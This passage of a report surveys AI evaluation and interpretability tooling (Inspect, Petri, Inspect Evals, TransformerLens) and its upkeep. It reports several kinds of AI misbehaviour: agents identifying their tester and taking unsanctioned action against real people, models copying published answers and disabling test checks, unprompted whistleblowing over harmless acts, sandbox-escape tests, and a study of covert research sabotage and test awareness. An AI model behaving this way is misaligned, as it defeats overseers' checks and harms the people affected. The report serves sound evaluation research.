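Some of the work that the leaderboard encouraged may not have improved capabilities much either. SemiAnalysis accused the leaderboard of leading open-source developers to produce models that were useless in practice. Interconnects' *In defense of the open LLM leaderboard*, by someone who had worked on the leaderboard early on, accepted part of this criticism but called the suggestion of total uselessness damaging. Tuning models to the leaderboard's question format also did not make them more capable.

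Both safety and capabilities researchers could have used substitutes such as HELM, which weakens the arguments for and against the harness. Without it, a three-person safety team would probably have lost more time than a company with its own evaluation department. But far more people work on capabilities than on safety, so even a small saving for each capabilities researcher could add up to more time saved overall. Nobody has measured either effect.

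## How did Inspect spread among governments, evaluators and companies?

lm-evaluation-harness suits agents poorly, because its standard tasks don't let a model act and then respond to the results. Inspect does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) released it in May 2024, and by mid-2026 the US government's evaluation centre and two independent evaluators, Apollo Research and METR, had adopted it. Anthropic was also checking each new Claude model with Petri, a tool that runs on Inspect.

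### One agent task from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model can repair a program that calculates payment dates but fails a leap-year test. According to UK AISI's *Inspect*, an evaluation combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The dataset contains the problems. Each problem has an input, which here is a message that the leap-year test is failing, and a target, which describes the right result. A problem can also list files, such as the faulty program, for Inspect to copy into the sandbox.

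The solver is the procedure that produces an answer. For this task it is an agent, and Inspect has a built-in one called ReAct. ReAct gives the model the problem and tools, such as those for running commands and editing text. The model uses these tools to run the tests, receives the error message, and changes the line that mishandles 29 February. It keeps working until it submits its work or reaches a limit.

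Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. UK AISI explained in *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* that this separates the model's code from the program that runs the test. AISI also warned that future agents might try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

The scorer then checks whether the repair worked. It should run the tests itself, preferably including some that the model hasn't seen, because the model could have deleted the failing test. In a hacking challenge, the scorer may only need to check that the answer contains a secret string, called a flag. The log records the model's messages, its tool calls, their results and the score, so the researcher can check how the model passed.

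Inspect lets researchers test a different model by changing one setting. It works with over 20 model providers and can run ready-made coding agents such as Claude Code.

### Why agents need more infrastructure

A factual quiz in Inspect needs a dataset, one call to the model for each question, and a scorer. The model only returns text, so it can't damage the tester's computer. In an agent test, the model also issues commands, and nobody can fully predict what they will do. In 2025, AISI's main concern was that agents would damage infrastructure by accident, but it was also running tests that asked agents to escape.

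AISI found existing sandboxes too limited. Some could run Python code safely, for example, but gave the agent no access to files or the internet. AISI released three sandbox plugins for Inspect, ranging from ordinary containers to full virtual machines for high-risk tests. It advises testers to decide separately which tools the model can use, how well to protect the host computer, and what the model can reach over a network. The payment program needs a command line but no internet, while a hacking test may need several simulated computers.

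Agent tests can also require much more computing. Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026) lists memory needs of about half a gigabyte for most of the ready-made tests in Inspect Evals, but up to 32 gigabytes for some that use containers. Testers also have to decide when to stop an agent, and Inspect lets them limit messages, tokens, time or cost. These limits affect the score. In 2026, AISI reported that raising the computing limit changed both agents' measured capability and how fast the best models appeared to be improving.

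Containing agents is still difficult, even for UK AISI. Its *Updates on AISI's work* describes how an agent inside a sandbox identified the organisation running it, despite countermeasures. Later in 2026, agents in a routine hacking evaluation took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and AISI changed its security measures.

### How Apollo and METR replaced their own tools

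AISI uses Inspect for many of its tests of the most advanced models, which shows that the software works at scale. Adoption by evaluators who already had a working alternative is better evidence that outsiders found it useful.

Apollo Research, a safety organisation that specialises in testing agents, had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework, but switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. It describes the drawbacks and benefits of switching in *Apollo is adopting Inspect*. Apollo would have less control over the design, might wait longer for new features, and could need weeks to convert its old tests. But converting tests for partners who used other software had been "quite painful", and several groups could build secure sandboxes better together than separately.

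AISI's developers seem to have helped adoption a lot by responding quickly to users. Apollo said that they often answered complex questions within hours and added many requested features by the next morning. Apollo predicted that switching to Inspect would be worth the effort because it would let Apollo build better tests faster.

Apollo wrote that it expected Inspect to gain secure sandboxes and interpretability tools, so its decision to use Inspect relied partly on AISI's future work. That was a bigger commitment than installing a finished product. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* later made the decision sound more like a judgement of existing features, quoting Apollo as citing these tools among features that would have taken it months to build.

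METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, also had a tool called Vivaria. METR (2024) compared the two and noted that Vivaria ran from a central server, whereas people ran Inspect from the command line. METR has since begun moving its own work to Inspect. It recommends Inspect for new projects and says it is winding down work on new Vivaria features (METR, *Vivaria*).

METR has also built Hawk, an open-source platform that lets its staff run Inspect evaluations on shared cloud computers. Mischa Spiegelmock of METR called Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations in a statement that AISI published. However, METR's own systems run slightly modified copies of Inspect, according to its *Installing the CLI*, so someone who installs Hawk from the public package index gets a slightly different program.

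### Adoption by CAISI and AI companies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It calls Inspect "the open-source framework that CAISI uses to run evaluations" in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). In its 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, CAISI used Inspect's built-in ReAct agent for the agent tests.

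That evaluation's message for policymakers was that V4 Pro was further behind American models than DeepSeek's own results suggested. Those results put it about level with American models released two months earlier, while CAISI's tests, some of which were not public, put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On a set of hard hacking challenges, V4 Pro scored an estimated 32%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5.

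Using the same software does not make evaluators' scores directly comparable. CAISI noted that its scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real programs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', and thought the likely reasons were differences in the instructions, the agent's design and the token budget. Inspect makes these choices easier to record and copy, but each evaluator still has to make them.

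Anthropic is the best-documented user of Inspect among AI companies. It said it had used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and *Inspect Petri*, from the evaluation non-profit Meridian Labs, confirms that the current version runs on Inspect. UK AISI had already listed Petri as an Inspect extension before it moved from Anthropic to Meridian Labs.

Evidence for several other users comes only from third parties:

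- Arcadia Impact, which was maintaining Inspect Evals, named the research organisation RAND as a user in a funding request.
- AISI said that other government institutions had adopted Inspect, but did not name them.
- AISI credited Groq, an AI chip company, with a benchmarking package for Inspect. UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions* also credits Hugging Face with a tool for running evaluations on its computers. Either could be the work of a few employees.

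Outsiders have also contributed to Inspect itself. Allaire, who created it, reported over 50 contributors in November 2024, including people at leading AI companies and other countries' safety institutes. AISI counted over 240 by June 2026.

### What Inspect Evals contains and how people use it

Inspect Evals had over 70 tests in July 2025, over 90 that September and over 200 by June 2026. One AISI page puts the number at over 1,000, possibly because it counts variants of the same test separately.

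The collection covers knowledge, mathematics, coding, hacking and safeguards, among other areas. It includes GPQA's difficult science questions, the hacking challenges in Cybench, and AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent will carry out harmful requests. Without the collection, many users would have to get each test working from its original code, which often has no maintainer.

Arcadia Impact described several uses of the collection besides scoring new models. Researchers modified existing tests to study whether models can detect that they are being tested. They measured how much a better agent design improved a model's score, and ran familiar tests to check that they had set up a new model correctly. Sid Black, who studies model internals at AISI, said the collection let his team test models more widely and make "stronger, more generalizable claims". Arcadia had asked for such statements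 to support its funding request, so they are probably more favourable than statements from a random sample of users would be.

The maintainers described their quality checks in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025). They run leading models on a new version of a test and investigate any score that differs from the published result by more than 5%. To save money, contributors often run only part of a test, spending up to $100 or using 10–20% of the questions.

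This check can't detect small errors reliably. If a model gets half of 100 randomly chosen questions right, the standard error is 5 percentage points. A perfect copy of the test would miss a published score by more than 5 points about a third of the time. A faulty copy that lowered scores by 5 points would still pass almost half the time. The check also measures agreement with the original code, which can contain bugs. Abbas and colleagues found that "buggy reference implementations" were one of their main obstacles.

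They also recommended better ways to compare models. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 50. If a researcher treats the two scores as unrelated, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 10 ± 13.7 points, so A's lead could be luck. But both models answered the same questions, so the researcher can instead calculate the difference on each question, d, and use

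standard error = (standard deviation of d) / √N

where N is the number of questions. If A alone got 15 questions right and B alone got 5, the interval narrows to 10 ± 8.5 points. A's lead is now larger than chance would easily explain, and the researcher didn't have to run any more tests.

### The faults that users named

In September 2025, Arcadia asked users of Inspect Evals for feedback and received detailed replies from six AISI staff and two CAISI staff. Some tests crashed because of errors in the code. Others failed silently because a tool was badly configured or because nobody noticed that the model had cheated. Users who didn't trust the tests did their own checks, duplicating work the shared collection was supposed to save.

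A major update to Hugging Face's software also stopped some tests from working, and Arcadia warned that other updates could change how a test behaves without anyone noticing. Inspect changes quickly too, with ten releases between 3 and 26 September 2026, according to UK AISI's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). Researchers repeating an old result therefore need to know the versions of Inspect, the test and the packages they depend on.

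Arcadia was asking for money to fix these faults, so it had a reason to stress them. But CAISI has published examples of the kind of silent failure that users feared. While attempting Cybench, GPT-5 searched the internet, found a published solution to a challenge and submitted the flag from it. The scorer accepted the flag because it was correct. CAISI found three such cases with GPT-5, one with o3 and none with nine other models.

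CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used Inspect to build an automatic reviewer. The reviewer gives several language models each transcript, a list of known ways to cheat and information about the intended solution. These models flag suspicious messages and rate their confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. The reviewer found that models being tested had disabled checks in coding tests, or crashed a server when the task was to exploit a particular weakness. It is one of the clearer examples of a safety tool built on Inspect, because it found errors that the ordinary scores did not show.

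### How one error can reach many results

Michael Schmatz of AISI said CAISI based its Cybench test on the public version in Inspect Evals. His account comes from outside CAISI, but he worked on AISI's hacking evaluations and was well placed to know. CAISI later published Cybench scores for seven models, ranging from 16.7 for DeepSeek R1 to 73.5 for GPT-5.

If, hypothetically, a broken tool in the public version made 4 of Cybench's 40 challenges impossible, no model could score above 90%. A model that would otherwise have solved all four would lose 10 points, while one that would have failed them anyway would lose nothing, so strong and weak models would look more alike. If CAISI had copied the broken tool, the error would affect its whole table. Academic papers that used the same package would have the same error, and readers could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

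Correcting the public version wouldn't necessarily correct CAISI's copy or change any published scores. Default settings can spread in the same way. One of Inspect's standard scorers uses a language model to judge whether an answer is right, and unless the user chooses another model, the tested model grades its own answers. If models score their own answers too highly, everyone who keeps the default will get inflated scores.

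Abbas and colleagues acknowledged that errors in a shared collection could spread through research and that relying on it could leave important abilities untested. But separate versions would have their own bugs, and fewer people would be looking for them. A shared collection is probably still the better choice if evaluators sometimes compare its results with an independent version. Generality Labs, which now maintains Inspect Evals, asks people who find a fault to upload their logs so that it can see what went wrong.

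### What Petri found

Petri automates tests that researchers used to build by hand. The researcher writes a short instruction, for example to test whether a model will flatter a user who seems to be having a manic episode. An "auditor" model plays an invented user and makes up the results of any tools. If the target model refuses or becomes suspicious, the auditor can go back and try a different approach. A "judge" model then scores the conversation for behaviours such as deception and sycophancy.

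Anthropic first demonstrated the tool in October 2025, using 111 instructions to test 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score for misaligned behaviour, slightly below GPT-5's. Both scored around 0.15, compared with over 0.4 for GPT-4o and two Gemini models. The results call for caution because Anthropic designed the test and its own model scored best. Anthropic also noted that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated about being tested, which made the comparison less certain.

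The individual conversations may be more informative than the ranking. Models with powerful tools and permission to act alone sometimes tried to report apparent wrongdoing by their fictional employer. Some did this even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or dumping clean water in the sea. Anthropic suggested that the models were responding to a familiar kind of story more than to any actual harm.

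Petri now includes over 170 instructions and 38 scoring categories. In 2026, Anthropic handed its development to Meridian Labs so that people would see Petri's results as neutral. Meridian Labs, which Allaire founded, also develops Inspect jointly with AISI.

### Testing whether models sabotage safety research

AISI used Petri to study whether AI research assistants would secretly sabotage safety work. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. In some scenarios, it had to help make either itself or another model less inclined toward self-preservation.

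Ordinary Petri conversations were often unrealistic, with suspiciously convenient tools and fake-looking results, so Souly and colleagues examined how Claude Code communicates with Anthropic's servers and built a close imitation. They tested it by comparing simulated conversations with records of AISI staff using Claude Code for similar work. The best model identified the simulation 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and most models did worse than chance. Sonnet 4.5 judged the imitation less test-like than ordinary Petri in 74% of comparisons.

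They found no confirmed sabotage. An automatic grader flagged some conversations, but people read a sample of them and found only false alarms. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 did often refuse openly, especially when the research would reduce a model's independence or contribute to their own training.

Models could still tell the sabotage scenarios from real use when asked, and they sometimes raised the possibility of a test without being asked:

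| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (early version) | 12.7% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.5% | 36.3% |

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use. Souly and colleagues also warned that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. Their result is evidence against frequent, careless sabotage by these four models, but it can't rule out rarer, more careful sabotage.

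AISI had built Inspect, Anthropic had built Petri to run on it, and AISI then adapted Petri for the study. Souly and colleagues could concentrate on making the scenarios realistic because they already had software to run an auditor, undo its steps and record the results.

### What Inspect alone did not supply

By 2026, AISI had spent two years building other systems around Inspect. In June, it published the Engineering Playbook, a guide to these systems that divides the work into five layers and links to the code where it was available.

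| Layer | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Software for writing, running and scoring tests, which is mainly Inspect |
| Isolate | Sandboxes that match the risk of each test |
| Connect | A checkpoint between researchers and model providers, to record use and control costs |
| Run | The computers, data and workspace that researchers use |
| Scale | Supercomputer capacity for running the largest open-weight models |

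Inspect provides most of the first layer and the connections to the second. Someone testing a closed model on a few hundred questions can manage with Inspect, a laptop and an account with the model provider. A government institute that runs hundreds of agents at once needs the rest too, because it has to stop one team from spending the whole budget, keep access keys safe, and find out afterwards who ran which model.

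AISI published the code for its Kubernetes plugin, which runs large numbers of sandboxes, but designed the plugin around its own computers. Other organisations may have to adopt some of AISI's conventions or adapt the plugin, according to UK AISI's *inspect-k8s-sandbox 0.4.0* (2026).

METR's Hawk overlaps with several of these layers. It has a login system, a central route to model providers, cloud computers for running tests and a shared log viewer. METR and AISI had stopped maintaining rival evaluation frameworks, but each still built its own platform for running Inspect at scale.

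## Who kept the tools working, and where did upkeep fall short?

The maintainers of Inspect Evals, a collection of tests built on Inspect, have to keep up with Inspect's rapid changes. Between late September and late November 2026, they raised the collection's minimum supported version of Inspect by 24 version numbers. They also got nearly all the tests running on Python 3.14. The UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-evals 0.22.0* (2026) had listed that version of Python as unsupported because packages such as PyTorch weren't ready for it, but by 23 November Generality Labs listed only one test that wouldn't run on it.

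### The work that follows a release

The most visible upkeep is adding support for new models. TransformerLens supported roughly two dozen model families when version 2.0 came out, according to Larson, and someone had to write code for each additional family and check the results against the original.

Maintainers also had to keep up with changes in other people's software. EleutherAI's notes for version 0.4.10 of lm-evaluation-harness list a fix to code that relied on an outdated part of vLLM, one of the programs the harness uses to run models. Three well-known tests needed new addresses for their data. In the same release, the maintainers stopped installing any model-running software by default. This made the package lighter, but an installation command from an old tutorial no longer installed everything users needed to test a model.

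Maintainers also spend time reviewing code that outsiders send in, because a wrong fix to a test changes the scores of everyone who uses it. EleutherAI's notes for version 0.4.12 of the harness list 59 changes. Baber Abbasi, who published the release, wrote ten of them, including a restructuring of how the harness loads its tests. Twenty-six people contributed for the first time, and one of them wrote thirteen bug fixes.

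When Meyer took over TransformerLens, its online documentation described features not yet in the released library, because the project built the site from unreleased code. He began keeping that code separate. Neuronpedia and NDIF also have to run servers, and their users lose access whenever those fail.

### Four maintainers at TransformerLens

Neel Nanda created TransformerLens in 2022 and later passed it to Joseph Bloom. Nanda said in a comment on Meyer's Manifund funding request that he hadn't been involved "for a while". The library continued without him, but by early 2024 people were spending too little time on it, and a long queue of contributions had gone unanswered.

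In late March 2024, Bloom asked Meyer whether he would take over, and Meyer started part-time within days. He had almost 15 years of experience as a software engineer but had been closely involved in AI safety for only about nine months. In his first month, he merged contributions from around 20 people. The library therefore had plenty of willing programmers but had lacked someone with the time and permission to accept their work. After clearing that backlog, Meyer wrote that the list of bug reports was still full of items nobody had addressed.

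Meyer hoped to work on the library full-time for at least a year, but had to raise the money in small amounts. Nanda suggested that he apply for a grant and funded two months of work on the redesign. Meyer later reported that he had funding to work full-time until the end of 2025. Larson replaced him as main maintainer in February 2026. Larson wrote only that Meyer needed to take a step back, so it isn't clear whether he did so because the funding ended.

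This was the best prepared of the handovers. Larson had worked with Meyer in an earlier job, followed the redesign since summer 2025 and contributed code since that autumn. Meyer stayed available for questions, and the TransformerLens page lists both men as maintainers. Larson released version 3.0 about two months after taking over. Some features had to wait. He planned to restore support for splitting a model across several GPUs within three months, but put bug fixes and the remaining outside contributions first.

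Meyer and Larson each got the job because the previous maintainer knew them. If Meyer hadn't had an interested former colleague, a redesign that took more than a year might have stalled shortly before its release.

### How Inspect Evals ran short of engineers

Inspect and Inspect Evals have separate teams, an arrangement that Jay Bailey, the technical lead of Inspect Evals, called "pretty confusing". AISI develops Inspect. In January 2025, it began paying Arcadia Impact, a London organisation, to maintain the tests in Inspect Evals, which Arcadia did with remote contractors.

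Arcadia used volunteers to add many of the tests. Abbas and colleagues describe five-week programmes in which one manager oversaw five to ten engineers, who planned and built tests and checked each other's work. This expanded the collection cheaply, but the tests still needed upkeep after the volunteers finished. The maintainers had to repeat their manual checks whenever a test changed.

In September 2025, Arcadia Impact warned that it was about to fall behind. It aimed to respond to new code and bug reports within three days, and to follow-up messages about code within 24 hours. Using its past records, it estimated that meeting these targets more than 80% of the time would take at least 68 hours of engineering work, but it expected to have fewer than 45.

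Arcadia didn't say what period these hours covered, but they were almost certainly weekly. If they had been monthly, the project would have needed less than half of one engineer's time, while Arcadia's new contract with AISI paid for the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff, or about 45 to 48 hours a week. The estimate appeared in a request for money, so Arcadia had a reason to make the shortage look serious. However, the 68 hours didn't allow for urgent requests or growing demand.

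Arcadia had asked AISI to fund 3 full-time staff, up from 1.5. It said it got 1.2 because of AISI's budget limits and a new requirement to pay 20% VAT out of the contract. Taking 20% off 1.5 leaves 1.2, so the tax alone could explain the cut.

The shortage Arcadia predicted may never have happened. Donors on Manifund gave the $50,000 it had requested, which it said would pay for about three full-time staff until the end of November. Some contributors had already been happy with the service. One said reviews usually arrived within 24 hours, and another, Anthony Duong, had five of his six contributions reviewed within three business days. However, Arcadia had asked for these statements to support its funding request, and it also reported that users and contributors found slow responses a significant problem.

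By May 2026, Inspect Evals contained over 120 evaluations, and its *About the Register* says that keeping them all compatible and reliable had become unsustainable. More engineers could not fully solve this problem. Maintainers can keep an old result reproducible by fixing the version of every package an evaluation uses, but two evaluations may then need different versions of the same package, which users can't easily install together. Thorough checks made evaluations more reliable but took too long to apply to every submission.

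On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals therefore stopped accepting code for new tests. Authors now keep the code in their own repositories and send the project a short file giving its location. Users install each of these tests separately, so an update to one can't break another. Most quality checks now provide information for users and don't affect whether a test is listed.

This saves the maintainers a lot of work, but it weakens one of the original reasons for the collection. Arcadia had promoted Inspect Evals as an alternative to unmaintained research code scattered across individual repositories. If the author of a newly listed test moves on to another project, users could again be left with unmaintained code.

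The project later restricted bug fixes as well. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide*, updated after the May change, welcomed them from the community. By 25 September, only pre-approved contributors could submit code. Everyone else had to report the fault and upload logs that demonstrated it. Generality Labs, the London non-profit maintaining the collection by then, gave no reason for the rule in its notice. One possible reason is poor AI-written code, which has led some other open-source projects to tighten their policies.

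The rule saves reviewers' time, but it could keep out useful help. At lm-evaluation-harness, the newcomer with thirteen bug fixes contributed more changes to version 0.4.12 than Abbasi did. Under Generality Labs' rule, that person would have needed approval before submitting any of those fixes.

### Who looks after the other tools

lm-evaluation-harness has a very small core team for such a widely used tool. Abbasi and Lintang Sutawika signed EleutherAI's notes for version 0.4.8 as "the LM Eval Harness team". Sutawika wrote none of the 59 changes listed for version 0.4.12, so Abbasi seems to have been doing most of the core work by then. EvalEval's *Evaluation Harness and Tutorials* also lists Abbasi and Biderman as chairs of a project to write tutorials for new users.

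SAELens and Neuronpedia share some maintainers. David Chanin, a SAELens developer, writes Neuronpedia's updates with its founder, Johnny Lin. Bloom helped create SAELens, and his connection with TransformerLens made it easier to divide work between the two projects. When Meyer removed a feature for sparse autoencoders from TransformerLens, he directed its users to SAELens. The NDIF team at Northeastern University and its partners maintain NNsight, and their public funding also covers the shared servers.

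Duong says he maintains SAELens and Neuronpedia. Over seven months, he also wrote 56 changes that the maintainers of Inspect and its related projects accepted, 28 of them in Inspect itself. They included support for another coding agent and a way to edit scores. He had grants for two of those months and worked unpaid for the other five, even though a government institute backs Inspect.

Inspect also depends heavily on its creator, J.J. Allaire, who previously founded the software company RStudio. Allaire developed Inspect during a sabbatical at AISI, according to Husain's *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (2025). Allaire's *Case Study* (2024) describes him as a staff engineer there, leading the project. UK AISI now names Meridian Labs, the non-profit Allaire founded, as its partner in developing Inspect. His PyPI account has 15 packages, including Inspect, Inspect Evals and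 two add-ons for Petri.

Support from two organisations could protect Inspect if AISI's budget or priorities changed. It would help less if Allaire stopped working on Inspect, because he is central to both organisations. Losing him would still probably be less disruptive than losing TransformerLens's only maintainer would have been in 2024, because AISI relies on Inspect for its own work and has other engineers who know it.

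### Which arrangements kept pace?

| Arrangement | Example | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Individual maintainers on short-term funding | TransformerLens | Fell behind new models until the redesign in 2026 |
| Small non-profit | lm-evaluation-harness | Mostly kept up, but was slow to block a setting that silently failed on reasoning models |
| Small non-profit | Inspect Evals | Grew to over 120 evaluations, then stopped accepting code for new ones |
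| Company that publishes weights and moves on | Gemma Scope | Arrived one month after Gemma 2, but nine months after Gemma 3 |
| Government institute | Inspect | Kept up, with frequent releases and support for over 20 model providers |

The government institute has the best upkeep record, but its tool, Inspect, was also one of the easier ones to maintain. Inspect usually sends text to a model and reads the reply, so it may need little or no new code when a provider releases another model. lm-evaluation-harness can rely on packages such as vLLM, whose developers add support for new models. First-time contributors added all four new ways of running models in version 0.4.12 of the harness. People who want the harness to work with their hardware or service have a good reason to contribute this code.

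Before version 3.0, TransformerLens developers had to rewrite each new architecture to support it. Version 3.0 removed that need, and the library then covered far more models, although it still had a single main maintainer and no large institution behind it. The earlier delays were therefore due at least partly to the library's design, since additional staff on the old version would still have had to rewrite each new architecture.

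AISI's funding also didn't guarantee good upkeep. AISI paid for both Inspect and the shared tests in Inspect Evals, but only Inspect Evals ran short of engineers. One likely reason is that AISI's own evaluations depend on Inspect, so its staff notice immediately when something breaks. They use the shared tests too, but they can fix a private copy without fixing the public version.

Company-released weights need a different kind of upkeep. An autoencoder for Gemma 2 still works on Gemma 2, even if Google DeepMind never updates it. SAELens' maintainers keep the files easy to load, and Neuronpedia keeps the pages online. But these small teams would struggle to cover the cost of training a complete suite for a new model if the company didn't release one, so the supply of new tools is unreliable.

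Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs in May 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*) and released a major update at the same time. Users got a new maintainer that already worked on related tools, and didn't have to wait for a volunteer to take over an abandoned project.

### Using AI for maintenance

In April 2026, Larson was developing a tool that uses Claude to write TransformerLens adapters. A contributor would give it the Hugging Face identifier of a new architecture, and Claude would draft the code that connects that architecture to the library. Larson presented this as a first step towards possibly automating the whole process.

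Adapters are a good candidate for automation because the project can test them. Version 3.0 came with checks that compare each adapter's output with the original model's. Somebody would also have to check the component names, because the outputs can match even when a name is wrong. If Claude gave one component's name to another, the original code would still run and predict the right words, but a researcher using the hook would study the wrong part of the model.

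Inspect Evals uses AI to write and review code. A language model gives each submission an initial review, and contributors should try to fix the problems it finds. The project also provides instructions for coding agents, mostly developed with Claude Code. According to UKGovernmentBEIS's *AGENTS.md*, agents should first read an automatically updated file about the project's conventions and common mistakes. They also record anything they are unsure about in a separate file for a person to check.

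The maintainers encourage people to use AI agents but want a human to take responsibility for the result. A person must review and test all AI-written code before submitting it, and an agent that opens a submission must mark it as a draft. The maintainers also ask people to write their own replies to human reviewers, because they don't want to talk to an AI that isn't labelled as one.

These systems could save the most time by helping to review code, since both TransformerLens and Inspect Evals had trouble finding enough reviewers. Using them only to write code faster could make that shortage worse. Setting up the systems also took a lot of work. Bailey, then the technical lead of a project that already had too few engineers, said that agents had taken up most of his time that quarter.

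## Did the tools speed up later safety research?

The tools probably helped researchers publish some safety studies sooner, but nobody can say how much sooner, because researchers can only guess when they would have published without TransformerLens, Gemma Scope or Inspect. The evidence ranges from users' praise to careful studies of shared tools in other sciences.

### What acceleration means

For a single result,

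acceleration = date it would have appeared without the tool − date it did appear

If a team published a lie detector for language models in March and would have published it in July without the tool, the tool sped up the team's result by four months. But if another team would have published the same thing in April without the tool, the field gained only one month. A tool could even delay a result by leading the team to pursue an approach that didn't work.

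Nobody can observe when a team would have finished a project without the tool, because the team does the project only once, with the tool. Researchers often address this kind of problem by comparing people who received something with similar people who didn't. A free release makes that difficult, since everyone can download the tool on the same day, and the people who choose to use it differ from those who don't.

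Heavy use of a tool doesn't prove that it sped up research. A library with thousands of users may have replaced another that was almost as good, or it may speed up a part of the work that wasn't a bottleneck. If coding takes two weeks of a six-month project, a tool that halves the coding time finishes the project one week sooner. Mockus treats his counts of dependent projects only as a proxy for what software contributes to science.

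### A worked estimate

All the inputs below are assumptions, chosen to show how the calculation works.

| Assumed input | Assumed value |
|---|---|
| Work needed to build and maintain the tool | 5,000 hours |
| Time the tool saves each group, after the time spent learning it | 30 hours |
| Groups that would otherwise have used a substitute | Half |
| Share of the saving that the substitute would have given | 80% |

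A group with no substitute gains the full 30 hours, while one that would have used the substitute gains only the remaining 20%, or 6 hours. The average is 18 hours per group.

- With 200 groups, the balance is 3,600 − 5,000 = −1,400 hours.
- With 500 groups, it is 9,000 − 5,000 = +4,000 hours.

The tool breaks even at about 280 groups. If no group had a substitute, it would break even at about 170, so a funder needs to know about the alternatives as well as the number of users.

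Even in the positive result, the thirty hours saved are less than a working week, so a typical group would publish a given study only a few days earlier. The estimate counts all hours equally, although an experienced engineer's time may be harder to replace than a student's. It also leaves out studies that nobody would have attempted without the tool.

### The evidence, from strongest to weakest

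Those otherwise unaffordable studies are the best evidence, because their cost gives some idea of what would have happened without the release. Arad and colleagues, for example, studied steering with autoencoders from all 68 layers of two Gemma models. At the earlier estimate of roughly $390 per large autoencoder, training 68 would have cost about $27,000, plus storage and engineers' time. A small university team might have raised that much for a major project, but probably not to test an idea that could easily fail. It would more likely have trained autoencoders for only a few layers. The release may therefore have let the study cover more layers rather than happen sooner.

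Shared computers can make a similar difference. *eDIF* (2025) describes a European counterpart to NDIF and notes that public supercomputers aren't designed for running a quick experiment, looking at the result and trying another. Without such a service, a group that can't rent enough GPUs may have to use a smaller model.

The next best evidence comes from organisations that dropped their own tools, as Apollo Research did when it switched to Inspect. Switching takes work, so it is stronger evidence than praise. But it shows only that Apollo expected to save time, not that any safety result appeared earlier. Organisations that tried Inspect and kept their own software also had little reason to announce it.

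Users' testimony is weaker evidence. When Arcadia Impact asked for statements to support its funding request for Inspect Evals, Ole Jorgensen of AISI's chemistry and biology team wrote that the collection let him "quickly and easily test hypotheses about new models". None of the statements Arcadia published included an estimate of the hours saved or an example of a finding that would have come later without the collection. Nanda came closer to claiming acceleration when he wrote on Manifund that open-source research tools are valuable for "accelerating the work of people outside big orgs". He disclosed that several of his own projects would benefit from the work he was funding.

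Simple statistical associations come last, because they usually can't separate the effect of a release from the reasons people released something. Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Position*, collected citation counts for papers accepted at five leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences from 2021 to 2025. Papers with public code averaged more than twice as many citations as those without it. They call this "correlational rather than causal", since they only compared the two groups' citation counts. Stronger teams may be more likely both to share code and to write papers that others cite. Code sharing also fell in 2025, and that year's papers have had little time to be cited, so combining the years could widen the gap.

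Adjusting for such differences helps, but it can introduce other problems. *Open Science in Astrophysics* (2026) reports a 26% citation advantage for free-to-read papers after adjusting for factors such as length. But the researchers had lengths only for the free papers, and they think the true advantage is probably a few percentage points smaller.

Hicsonmez and colleagues also counted how often one paper's code acknowledged code from elsewhere. The most popular fifth of the acknowledged projects received 81.5% of the acknowledgements. TransformerLens, Inspect and the other tools in this history are among the few that many people adopted, so their record probably makes investments in research infrastructure look better than they are on average.

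### Stronger evidence from other sciences

Economists have found releases that changed access for some research topics much more than for others. They can compare the two sets of topics before and after such a release, a method called difference-in-differences.

*Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2010) studied a large American library of cell lines and other biological materials. In the 1980s and 1990s, the library took over three collections, two because the institutes that held them had funding problems and one because the scientist in charge changed jobs. Those reasons had little to do with how promising the materials were. Furman and Stern tracked citations to 108 articles about the transferred materials and to 108 similar articles about other work.

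Articles about the transferred materials had over 220% more citations than the others, but much of that gap arose because they were more important to begin with. Furman and Stern estimated that the transfer itself raised citations by 57% to 135%. They also checked whether biologists had switched from one material to another. If so, citations to closely related articles by the same scientists should have fallen, but they rose. MIT News' *How research goes viral* reports the two economists' rough calculation that such libraries cut the cost per citation tenfold.

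Other scientists could already get these materials before the transfer, but from smaller collections with fewer quality checks. The study therefore measured the benefit of more reliable access, which Inspect Evals tried to provide for scattered test code. The increase in citations was about 40% soon after the transfer and over 125% ten years later. On that timescale, it's too early to judge tools released in 2024, although an autoencoder is unlikely to stay useful for as long as a cell line.

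A more recent example comes from Google DeepMind. In July 2021, it gave away hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by its AlphaFold system. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, used the fact that laboratories had already worked out the structures of about 8% of the proteins in a major database. The release added little information about those proteins and a great deal about the rest. Their comparison works roughly like this:

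relative change = (unsolved after ÷ unsolved before) ÷ (solved after ÷ solved before) − 1

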